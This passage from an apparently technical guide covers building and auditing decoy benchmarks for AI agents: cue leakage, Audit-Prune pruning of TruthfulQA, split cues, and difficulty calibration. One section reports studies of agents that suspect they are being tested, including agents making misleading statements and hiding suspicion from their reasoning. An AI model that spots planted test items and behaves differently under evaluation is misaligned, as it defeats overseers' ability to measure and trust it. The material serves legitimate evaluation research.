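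The figure of 194 assumes the pairs are independent. If the builder makes five pairs from each base task and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the audit needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many pairs, or 427. A trained audit may need even more, because the model also has to learn the cue, and five-fold cross-validation on 194 pairs leaves only about 155 for training.

Very large audits can detect leaks too small to matter. In a sample of 400 of Ovcharov's filtered questions, nine models looked no better than chance. On all 8,128, one of the nine, DeepSeek R1, scored 1.5 points above the score expected from its position habit alone, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. A leak of that size would hardly change a benchmark's results, so the builder should decide in advance how large a leak would matter and use that to calculate the number of pairs.

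## Removing leakage and judging a clean result

When an audit finds a cue, the builder has to repair or drop the items. Suppose an audit given only the hotel pages picks the right hotel 70% of the time, and a narrower audit traces this to page length. Decoy pages average 340 words and genuine pages average 300.

### Four repairs

| Repair | For the hotel pages | Main cost | Cue it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
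| Rewrite all candidates by one process | One model rewrites every page to about 320 words | Somebody has to check every fact again | Shortened pages lose details, and lengthened ones gain filler |
| Balance the cue | Swap long decoy pages for shorter ones | It uses up spare decoys | The shorter pages may all come from small guesthouses |
| Add items with the cue reversed | Write pairs in which the genuine page is longer | There are more items to write and check | The added pairs may share a recognisable style |
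| Delete items | Remove the pairs that reinforce the cue most | The benchmark shrinks and may lose whole topics | Another cue may become stronger in what is left |

Rewriting a decoy's style can also change its answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, had a language model write false answers to questions about common misconceptions, using words like "No" and "Never" that are more typical of true answers. In the first batch, supposedly false answers repeatedly came out true, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." After the researchers improved the instructions, a checking model still found that 40 of 111 accepted pairs had drifted from the plain version of the false claim. Similarly, if rewriting a hotel page drops the line about the nine steps, the agent has no way to reject the decoy.

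The best way to reverse a cue is to reuse the same candidates. In the garage example, the builder can keep both programs and add a second version of the task with the altered rule for stays over ten hours, so that the correct program and the decoy swap roles. Both programs still pass the visible tests. If the benchmark includes both versions, a model given only the programs will choose the same one each time and score exactly 50%. However, not every pair has a believable second task. For example, it is hard to invent a traveller who needs nine steps at the door.

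### Six cues in TruthfulQA

Deletion needs no new text, so the existing labels stay valid. Namjoo and colleagues tested it on a 790-question version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each question has one true and one false answer. For example, one true answer is that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system, and the false answer is that they grow into watermelons in your stomach.

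A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, labelled each answer true or false without seeing the question. It used six features of the answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much of it is hedging ("probably", "often"), how many words it has, their average length, and how varied they are. In five-fold cross-validation that kept each pair in the same fold, the regression labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

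Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and removing both negation features cut the AUC to 0.592. The gap is partly natural, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that style shouldn't predict the right answer so well in a general test of truthfulness.

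The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a benchmark of invented answers, because its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, includes 10,000 test items copied from HaluEval QA, and the AUC on those is 0.971. Builders should therefore audit borrowed items before using them.

### How Audit-Prune works

Namjoo and colleagues call their deletion method Audit-Prune. It works like this:

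1. Choose the highest acceptable AUC. They recommend 0.53 for TruthfulQA.
2. Fit the logistic regression to all the pairs, which gives each feature a weight.
3. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues. For each feature, take the difference between the two answers in standard deviations and multiply its size by the size of the feature's weight. Add up the results, but count a feature only if the pair differs in the same direction as the average pair.
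4. Remove the pair with the highest score.
5. Refit the regression, recalculate the average differences and measure the AUC again. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the AUC is no higher than the limit.
6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC over the limit. Repeat until none can.

Suppose page length has a weight of 0.8 and number of photos a weight of 0.3, and decoy pages tend to have more of both. In one pair, the decoy's page is 1.5 standard deviations longer but has fewer photos. The pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The photo count adds nothing to the score because decoys usually have more photos, not fewer.

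Like the rescoring used on VSI-Bench, refitting keeps the deletions from creating a new cue. Suppose the decoy's page is longer in 60 of 100 pairs and shorter in the other 40. Once the builder has deleted 20 of the 60, length no longer helps identify the decoy. A builder who ranked the pairs only at the start could keep deleting from the same group until the longer page was usually the genuine one. With refitting, the weight on length falls to about zero, so the next deletions depend on other features. On TruthfulQA, deleting pairs in a fixed order never brought the AUC below 0.583. Refitting brought it down to 0.528 with 476 of the 790 pairs left, including 89 that the last step had restored.

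### What the pruning achieved

The six features now label 52.2% of answers correctly, close to chance. This figure probably makes the pruned set look slightly cleaner than it is, because the algorithm used the same audit to decide when to stop. Namjoo and colleagues also compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, which left an AUC of 0.603 at the same size. That comparison favours Audit-Prune because it measures the same features that Audit-Prune removes.

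Pruning left only one of ten politics questions and three of 16 on nutrition, but 14 of 16 on misquotations. One question isn't enough to show how a model handles politics, although Namjoo and colleagues call the pruning broad because every category keeps at least one pair. A builder who prunes should therefore expect to write replacements.

To test whether pruning changed how the benchmark ranks models, they scored 14 open-weight models on the full and pruned sets and found a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them scored below 0.915, so pruning changed the order somewhat more than random deletion usually does, but chance could explain the difference. A model that had benefited from the cues should fall in the ranking, so a perfect correlation isn't the aim. The models were small and mostly old, ranging from a reduced version of GPT-2 to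 a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

The tests with flipped cues used 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length typical of true ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, each using a different language model to turn text into numbers, and checked how often they preferred the true answer. Five improved significantly when trained on the pruned set:

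| Classifier | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |

The random subsets show that the gain didn't come from having fewer pairs. The other four classifiers didn't change significantly, and neither did any of the nine on 131 pairs written in a natural style.

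A classifier trained on the pruned set learns less about style, but some cues remain. Of the five classifiers that improved, two only rose to about chance. The six-feature classifier chose the false answer in every flipped pair, even after training on the pruned set. The flipped pairs exaggerate the cues, so even a slight remaining preference for negation was enough to mislead it. These tests used models trained on TruthfulQA, so they don't directly show that the pruned benchmark gives more accurate scores for models that are only tested on it.

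### Why a clean audit is not proof

A near-chance audit result shows only that one model found no useful cue in the part of the item it was given. The six features, for example, miss a lot. The language model that Chandak and colleagues trained on answer choices alone scored 83% on the two-choice TruthfulQA, well above the six features' 68.9%, though some of its accuracy may come from knowledge of the facts rather than from style.

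A cue can also be detectable only when the parts of an item are read together. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They put one code word in each sentence and chose the combinations so that neither word alone revealed the label but the two together always did. A model that saw both sentences could therefore get every label right without understanding either one.

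The simplest version is an exclusive-or, in which the answer depends on whether two cues match. Suppose some requests and hotel pages write prices with a euro sign and others with "EUR":

| Price in the request | Price on the page | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| €150 | €140 | Genuine |
| €150 | 140 EUR | Decoy |
| 150 EUR | €140 | Decoy |
| 150 EUR | 140 EUR | Genuine |

Half the pages with a euro sign belong to genuine hotels, and so do half the pages with "EUR". An audit of only the pages or only the requests therefore scores 50%, but an agent that sees both can score 100% by choosing the page whose currency format matches the request.

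This could easily happen by accident. Suppose a model writes each request and its right hotel together, in the same price format, and the builder reuses that hotel as the decoy for another traveller. Each hotel's page is the right answer once and a decoy once, so the pages are balanced, but an agent can still pick the right hotel by matching its price format to the request's.

A logistic regression would miss this cue, as it would in the earlier table of hotel prices and ratings, so the builder needs a model that can learn combinations or an extra feature that records whether the formats match. Another useful audit is to remove only the evidence that distinguishes the right choice from the decoy. For the hotels, the builder deletes the wheelchair message and the lines about the entrances, keeps everything else, and trains a model on what remains. If the model beats chance, the remaining data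 contains a cue, possibly a split one.

Split cues also occur in real data. Feng and colleagues trained a model on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair, and it scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the withheld first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model now solved about 15% of the questions it had been getting wrong. In one case the added noun was "camera" and the second sentence described a boy crying. The model correctly guessed "contradiction" without seeing the rest of the first sentence, probably because children near cameras in the training captions were usually smiling.

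Nobody can list every possible cue in advance, so for each audit a builder should report which parts of the item the model was given, whether it was trained, how many pairs there were, and the interval around the score.

### Available cues and used cues

Conversely, a failed audit shows that a cue is available, but an agent that sees the whole item may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by changing the context and keeping the cue the same.

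They took examples that a model could solve from the second sentence alone or from simple word patterns, and edited the rest of each example so that the right label changed. In one, the second sentence is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original caption placed her in a green field, so the sentence was false, and the edit moved her to the Sahara, which made it true. A model that relied only on the second sentence would give the old answer to both versions.

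Half of the 600 edited examples came from SNLI and half from a related dataset about whether new information makes a claim more or less likely. RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data with all its cues, got 75% to 90% right in seven of the eight groups of edits. The exception was SNLI examples that changed from "might be true" to "definitely true", where it scored 42%. It averaged about 73% over the six SNLI groups, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that these models do use context, and they mostly did, but the cues may have caused some of the 18-point drop. The edited captions may also have been harder.

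A decoy builder can run the same test with the two versions of the garage task. An agent that reads the rules will switch programs when the rules change, while an agent that prefers the tidier program will choose the same one both times. If nearly all the agents switch, the leak probably had little effect on their scores. The builder should still fix the leak, because a later model may learn to use it.

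### When the agent suspects a planted item

The whole set-up can also be a cue. If an agent finds two hotels with the same price and rating, and one has nine steps, it may guess that the steps are a trap. It can then choose the other hotel without looking for the wheelchair message, and would do worse on an ordinary booking page where nothing looks suspicious.

Builders can look for suspicion in the agent's written reasoning, but searching for the word "test" isn't enough. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) warns that the word doesn't always indicate suspicion, since an agent may be testing its own code. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separates thinking that the user wants to test the model from recognising that a prompt comes from a benchmark, and doesn't count the word "trick" by itself. It makes sense to record all of these separately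 for decoys. An agent that reasons "the steps must be the catch" has found a cue, even if it never mentions an evaluation.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) includes one of the most detailed recent checks for whether agents suspect that their situation is artificial. Its agents assign work in a simulated company, where planted private messages give two of them a reason to avoid a colleague. The study uses no decoys, but an agent could suspect the messages just as it could suspect a decoy. A language model first flags any agent whose reasoning seems to treat the situation as artificial, then lists the sentences responsible, and finally rereads each one in context. The rereading matters because the agents are AI assistants within the story, so an agent that calls itself an AI hasn't necessarily realized that the company is simulated.

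The first stage flagged 140 of 350 agents, and the last stage discarded 62% of the listed sentences. That left 90 agents, or 26% of the 350, that suspected somebody had constructed the situation. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly from the way its clock moved. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents and Kimi K3 for one, so a builder should measure suspicion for each model.

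Suspicion didn't clearly change what the agents did. Of the 41 suspicious agents with a colleague to avoid, 34 made false or misleading statements, compared with 66 of 89 that showed no awareness. Taraz and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a modest one in either direction is possible. The comparison is observational, and most of the suspicious agents ran on the same two models. To test for an effect on decoys, a builder could add an obvious sign of testing, such as a folder named `eval_items`, to a random half of the runs and compare how often agents choose the decoy.

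An agent may also suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and Taraz and colleagues couldn't read the full reasoning of the closed models they tested. A builder can instead judge the realism of the items directly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has a judge compare each test transcript with a real one and pick the more realistic. A third of the real transcripts include misbehaviour, so bad behaviour doesn't by itself mark a transcript as a test. Similarly, for hotel bookings, some of the real comparison threads should include an old message that affects the choice.

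Some precautions make a planted item less obvious. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated criminal investigations, keeps task labels, scoring rules and mentions of simulation out of the instructions. Its records also contain ordinary complications, such as sensor errors and cars shared by a household. A hotel benchmark could include unrelated messages and a longer list of hotels. It should also start a new conversation for each item. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), suspicion grew as one conversation went on, and one character complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios. Each character saw each item only once, so this illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it. Still, separate conversations are easy to arrange.

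## Setting how hard decoys are to detect

A decoy is useless if every agent rejects it or every agent falls for it, even if it matches the visible signal, fails the hidden objective and leaks no clues. The builder therefore has to measure how hard the decoy is to detect and know how to adjust that difficulty.

### Which solver, and on what budget

How hard a decoy is to detect depends on the agent and its budget, such as 20 page views or ten minutes. An agent that runs out of page views before it reaches the line about the entrance may do no better than chance at choosing between Hotels A and B. With ten more views, the same agent may nearly always choose Hotel A. A result such as "agents avoided the decoy 60% of the time" means little unless it is reported with the agents' names and budgets.

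Detecting a decoy is also a different task from producing a genuine solution, and it can be easier or harder. If only three of the 200 hotels in Porto suit the traveller, finding one may take dozens of searches, but telling Hotel A from Hotel B only requires reading one old message and two pages. With the garage program, detection may be harder. Most models could write the correct fee calculation at once, but a model reviewing the decoy might miss that it caps the hours instead of the fee. If an agent has to find its own candidates, its score reflects both kinds of difficulty. To measure detection alone, the builder gives the agent the genuine solution and the decoys and asks it to choose.

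Run time and cost can reflect difficulty that success rates miss. Tracebit (2026), a security vendor, tested OpenAI's Astra model as an attacker on systems with planted traps, including false documents and false routes to a target. With all the traps in place, the average run took 81 minutes instead of 9 and cost $21.77 instead of $5.55, while the number of objectives completed fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Tracebit was testing its own traps, and the run times include useful work, so the figures are more useful as an example of the measure than as evidence of the traps' effect.

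### Four settings

| Setting | Easier to detect | Harder to detect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the violation | Nine steps | One high step | A two-centimetre sill is arguable |
| Steps to the evidence | The wheelchair is in today's request | An old thread mentions it in passing | The agent must be able to open the thread |
| Number of decoys | One | Nine | Somebody has to confirm each one |
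| Similarity to the genuine solution | Only Hotel A's page mentions a lift | Both pages do, but Hotel B's lift is at the top of the steps | Hotel B must stay inaccessible |

The builder should change one setting at a time. Moving the wheelchair message to a longer thread, for example, increases both its distance and the amount of reading, so it is better to move the message within a thread of fixed length. A setting may also have no effect on some agents. An agent that never opens the thread will behave the same whether the decoy has one step or nine.

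### Correcting for chance

An agent that guesses among k decoys and one genuine solution is right 1/(k + 1) of the time, or 50% with one decoy, 25% with three and 10% with nine. Raw scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of decoys.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, provides a common scale. It assumes that a solver gives each candidate an internal score for how right it seems, and that these scores vary from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the average score of genuine solutions and that of decoys, in standard deviations. A solver that can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formula for a choice between two candidates:

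accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

The √2 comes from comparing two scores, whose difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. A d′ of 1 gives Φ(0.71), or 76% correct. The same formula gave the AUC for page length.

For more decoys, Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, use the general version:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵏ dx

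Here φ(x − d′) is the probability density of the genuine solution's score at x, and Φ(x)ᵏ is the probability that all k decoys score lower.

| Decoys | Chance | Accuracy if d′ = 1 | Accuracy if d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 3 | 25% | 55% | 82% |
| 9 | 10% | 34% | 67% |

A score of 55% against three decoys is therefore better than 60% against one, which corresponds to a d′ of only 0.36. Eye test scores also depend on the number of options. *ASTEROID*, a four-option test of depth perception, defines a patient's threshold as the signal needed for 75% correct. Its thresholds had to be corrected before they could be compared with those from a two-option test, because reaching 75% takes a d′ of about 1.7 with four options and 0.95 with two.

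The formula assumes that the solver's impressions of the decoys vary independently, which often won't hold. An agent that has read the wheelchair message can reject nine hotels with steps almost as easily as one. Suppose it finds the message in 52% of runs, always chooses correctly when it does, and guesses when it doesn't. It scores 76% against one decoy, as in the table, but 57% against nine, compared with 34% in the table. Running the same items with one decoy and with nine shows which description fits better.

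Stanislaw and Todorov's formula for choices also requires that the solver doesn't favour any position in advance, and agents often do. Researchers at MIT Media Lab ran 17 agents through more than 80,000 shopping experiments and found that the order of the products strongly affected what the agents chose. Randomising the order stops this from favouring the decoy or the genuine solution, but a position preference still makes d′ look too low. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives a correction:

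d′ = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2

H is how often the agent picks the first candidate when the first is genuine, F is how often it picks the first when the second is genuine, and z converts a probability back into standard deviations. If H is 90% and F is 40%, the agent is right 75% of the time, which would give a d′ of 0.95 without the correction and gives 1.09 with it.

Accuracy can be misleading when a test shows one candidate at a time and asks the agent to accept or reject it. Georgeson imagines doctors who are right about 80% of X-rays with tumours and 80% of those without, and a machine that is right about 98% and 62% respectively. Both average 80%, but d′ (without the √2) is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the machine. The machine is better at telling the two kinds of X-ray apart, but it reports tumours too often, which lowers its accuracy. With the same d′ and no such bias, it would be right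 about 88% of the time. A suspicious agent that rejects nearly everything has the opposite bias, and its accuracy can also understate its ability.

An agent that makes no mistakes has an infinite d′, so analysts cap it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models tell AI-written text from human text, caps the AUC based on the number of texts, which limits d′ to 3.64 for 100 pairs. Differences in d′ between agents near this ceiling mean very little.

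### Faults that tests can expose

When the agent can run a program, the budget may be a number of tests. If a fault makes the program fail 10% of possible tests, seven independently drawn tests expose it with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The number of random tests needed for an even chance of exposing the fault is a convenient measure of difficulty. It can be calculated from the share of tests failed, which Kiele and colleagues used to measure how subtle their mutants were.

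The garage decoy gives the wrong fee for 2 of the 31 stays from 0 to 30 hours, so an agent needs to test 11 random stays for an even chance of exposing it. The version with `hours <= 4` is wrong for only one stay, so the agent needs 22. Both figures assume that the agent works out the right fee for each stay. An agent that only checks whether the program crashes will never expose either fault. One that chooses stays near the €10 maximum could find the garage decoy's fault in one or two tests.

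### Raising the number of decoys in AgentCE-Bench

In each task of *AgentCE-Bench*, published in April 2026, the agent fills the hidden slots in a partly completed grid of five rows and seven columns, such as a course timetable. Each hidden slot has 25 candidates. Local constraints apply to one slot, and global constraints apply to the whole grid.

In one timetable, a slot needs a course with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460, and the whole timetable may cost at most 10,895. The right course costs 379. Of the other 24 candidates, 17 break a local constraint. The remaining seven are decoys, which satisfy the local constraints but make the complete timetable break a global one. For instance, if the right timetable costs 10,850, replacing the 379 course with one at 450 respects the slot's limit but raises the total to 10,921. The total stays under the limit while other slots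 are still empty, so the violation isn't visible yet.

The generator adds decoys one slot at a time. To test a new decoy, it tries every combination of right answers and decoys in the earlier decoy slots, with right answers in the later ones. It accepts the decoy only if every resulting grid breaks a global constraint. This leaves exactly one solution, because the generator checked every grid containing decoys when it added the last decoy in that grid.

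The decoy budget B is the total number of decoys in a task. (The paper at one point describes B as the number in each slot, but B goes up to 25, and a slot has room for only 24 decoys because one of its 25 candidates is the right answer.) Raising B replaces plainly bad candidates with decoys, so the lists stay the same length. This design is useful to copy because any fall in the score then comes from the decoys and not from extra reading.

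To test the setting, the researchers raised B from 0 to 25 on tasks with 15 hidden slots. The scores of three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all fell consistently. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them. The trend is better evidence than the score at any one value of B, because the paper's main set has only six tasks, one from each domain, for each combination of B and number of hidden slots. A single task therefore moves a combination's score by 17 points.

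Thirteen models attempted all 324 tasks in the main set:

| Models | Average score, in the order listed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 dense: 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 0.6%, 3.4%, 36.1%, 46.0%, 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts: 35B, 122B, 397B | 69.1%, 75.0%, 84.9% |
| MiniMax: M2, M2.1, M2.5 | 44.1%, 57.1%, 58.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.9% |
| MiroThinker-mini | 10.2% |

These averages also depend on the number of hidden slots, which ranges from 1 to 21. More slots mean more steps even without decoys, so the number of slots mainly controls how hard it is to produce a solution.

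The same number of decoys can also produce very different tasks. In one example, the generator divides 15 decoys among four slots as 7, 5, 2 and 1. That leaves 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 ways to fill the grid without breaking a local constraint, and one of them is right. Putting all 15 decoys in one slot would leave 16 ways, and putting one in each of 15 slots would leave 32,768. A builder who wants comparable tasks should fix how the decoys are divided among slots as well as the total.

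The generator makes decoys mainly by exceeding upper limits, so a decoy will often cost more or carry more credits than the right answer. An agent might therefore avoid many decoys without adding anything up, by always taking the cheapest candidate allowed in each slot. Anyone who copies the method should run that rule as a baseline.

Finally, the task description includes the global constraints, and the agent can use a tool a limited number of times to check whether the whole grid satisfies them. The scores therefore measure planning under known rules. In the hotel example, this would mean telling the agent that the entrance must be level.

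### Item response curves

An average pass rate doesn't show whether a decoy separates strong solvers from weak ones. An item response curve does, by plotting the probability of passing an item against the solver's ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use the two-parameter version:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty b is the ability θ at which a solver passes half the time, and its discrimination a measures how steeply the pass rate rises with ability around that point. If a is 1, a solver one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a solver one unit below passes 27%. One item in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a discrimination of about 2.45, which makes those figures 92% and 8%. Such an item separates solvers near its difficulty very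 well but gives almost no information about solvers far above or below it.

This curve falls to zero for weak solvers, but a solver that guesses between two hotels is right half the time, so some versions add a guessing parameter. Bradley and Massof argue that these models still don't describe forced choices properly. They instead set d′ = θ − b in their accuracy formula, which already accounts for chance. They also show that the Rasch model, the simplest item response model, is a good approximation when every item has the same small number of options. The Rasch model makes all the curves equally steep. Its reliance on a fixed number of options is a reason not to fit two-way and ten-way choices together in it.

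The main obstacle is getting enough solvers. For the Rasch model, Wright and Tennant's *Sample Size Again* recommends 30 respondents for a pilot. Fifty well-chosen respondents are enough to estimate an item's difficulty to within 1 unit of its stable value with 99% confidence, and 200 are enough to estimate it to within 0.5. An error of 1 unit is large, since a solver who seems to have a 50% chance of passing an item could really have a chance anywhere from 27% to 73%.

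Steepness is harder still to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models, far more than most builders will test. They split the models in half, found the 25 steepest items in one half, and refitted the curves for those items in the other. On two safety benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their steepness. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

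With five or ten solvers, two simple statistics are better than fitted curves: the share of solvers that pass the item, and the correlation between passing it and the total score. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes both. With six solvers, the correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so it is only useful for choosing which items to reread. If the strongest agents fail a decoy that the weakest avoid, the label may be wrong. Fifty runs of one model give a good estimate of its pass rate but still count as one solver.

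Small samples affect comparisons between solvers less than they affect estimates of item difficulty. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995) recalculated item difficulties from only 30, 50 or 100 candidates in *Item Recalibration and Stability*. The difficulties were quite unstable, but no candidate's ability estimate moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 units. A builder may therefore be able to rank agents without knowing which decoy is hardest.

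Even a good fit describes only the solvers and wording that the builder used. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to the Rasch model because models can differ systematically in which items are easier for them, so there may be no single order of difficulty. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), the steepness of the same maths problems had an average rank correlation of only 0.10 between languages. A builder who translates the hotel pages should therefore calibrate the items again.

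### Do people and models find the same items hard?

The available evidence suggests that the questions models find hard match poorly with the ones people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how hard questions were for students. The rank correlation with the real difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models agreed more with one another than with the students' results. This evidence is indirect because the questions a model rates as hard may not be the ones it gets wrong.

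*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic short-answer marking, gives more direct evidence about performance. It found that how consistently people marked a question did not reliably predict how well language models marked it. But disagreement between markers is only one kind of difficulty, and neither study used decoys.

A builder should therefore not rely on people or a language model's opinion to rank decoys by how hard they are for agents to detect. People are still essential for checking that a decoy is fair, because one that careful people can't detect with the agent's tools is probably faulty.

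### Calibrating a set

1. Make several levels of one setting and keep everything else the same.
2. Pilot every level with a weak, a middling and a strong solver, and with people who have the same tools and time. Run each item several times.
3. Discard items at the floor or the ceiling. At the ceiling, every solver always passes. At the floor, nobody beats chance, including the people. If people pass and all the models fail, keep the item, since it leaves room for better models.
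4. Check that accuracy falls from level to level in the intended order. If it doesn't, look for a cue or an error before relabelling the levels.
5. Freeze the items, prompts, tools and budgets, and give the set a version number.
6. Recalibrate when models improve. Once strong agents pass nearly everything, add a harder level and run a few older solvers on both versions, so that readers can relate the new scores to the old ones.

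The table gives invented pilot results for 200 hotel pairs at each level, where chance is 50%.

| Where the traveller mentions her wheelchair | Weak | Middling | Strong | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's request | 81% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| The same thread, three weeks ago | 58% | 76% | 93% | 94% |
| Another thread | 51% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| A blurred photo | 50% | 51% | 52% | 55% |

The levels are in the intended order of difficulty. For the middling solver, d′ falls from 2.3 to 1.0 and then to 0.5 over the first three levels. The photo level is at the floor for every solver, so its evidence is probably unreadable, and the builder should drop that level. Today's request is nearly at the ceiling for the strong solver but still separates the weak solver from the middling one.

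Discarding single items requires more caution than discarding whole levels. If three solvers each pass an item 80% of the time and each runs four times, all 12 runs will succeed about 7% of the time, and the item will seem to be at the ceiling. Discarding items also tunes the set to the pilot solvers, so published comparisons should rest on models that took no part in the pilot, just as they should exclude a reference solver used for selection.

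### Control conditions

When an agent books Hotel B, the builder can look for the reason by rerunning the same pairs with one change:

- **Objective stated.** The request adds that the entrance must be level. The agent still has to open the pages.
- **Evidence in view.** The old message and the line about each entrance appear beside the price and rating, with no comment on their importance.
- **Plainly bad candidate.** Hotel C, which is too expensive and poorly rated, replaces Hotel B.

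When the decoy's rating exactly matches Hotel A's, these three conditions can't show whether an agent prefers the visible signal. An agent that ranks hotels by rating first and access second will still choose Hotel A, because access breaks the tie. The builder therefore also repeats the evidence-in-view condition with the decoy's rating raised from 8.8 to 9.3.

Here are invented results for four agents, as the share of 200 runs in which each chose the genuine hotel:

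| Agent | Ordinary item | Objective stated | Evidence in view | In view, decoy rated 9.3 | Plainly bad candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52% | 94% | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| Q | 49% | 92% | 54% | 8% | 98% |
| R | 90% | 95% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| S | 50% | 53% | 51% | 49% | 52% |

Agent P chooses well once it has the evidence, so its main problem was that it didn't look for it. Agent Q still guesses when it sees the wheelchair message and the nine steps side by side, but it does well when the request mentions the entrance, so it seems unable to connect the two facts.

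Agent R has the best score on the ordinary items, yet it takes the higher-rated hotel with steps in 65% of runs. It can use the evidence but favors a better rating. This kind of agent may be common, since the MIT Media Lab experiments found that ratings and prices also strongly affected agents' choices. Agent S can't reject Hotel C. It may be unable to use the booking tool, or it may always pick the first hotel, and in either case its ordinary score doesn't measure whether it pursues the hidden objective.

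Agent Q's results don't show whether it failed to realise that the traveller couldn't climb the steps, or realised this but acted only on requirements she had stated. The builder can ask Q, in a separate run, which hotel she could enter. A right answer shows that Q can make the connection when asked, but the question directs its attention to the entrance, so Q might still miss the connection while booking.

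Placing the message in view saves the agent a search, but it has a similar side effect because it also hints that the message matters. Agent P's improvement may therefore overstate its failure to look. Showing an equally prominent but irrelevant old message, such as one about her taste in music, weakens the hint.

The same average score can also have different causes. An agent that scores 75% on the ordinary items may have found the evidence in half its runs and guessed in the rest, or it may have found the evidence every time but often reasoned badly. The builder can use the record of tool calls to separately score the runs in which the agent opened the thread and both pages, though the record can't show whether the agent took in what it opened.
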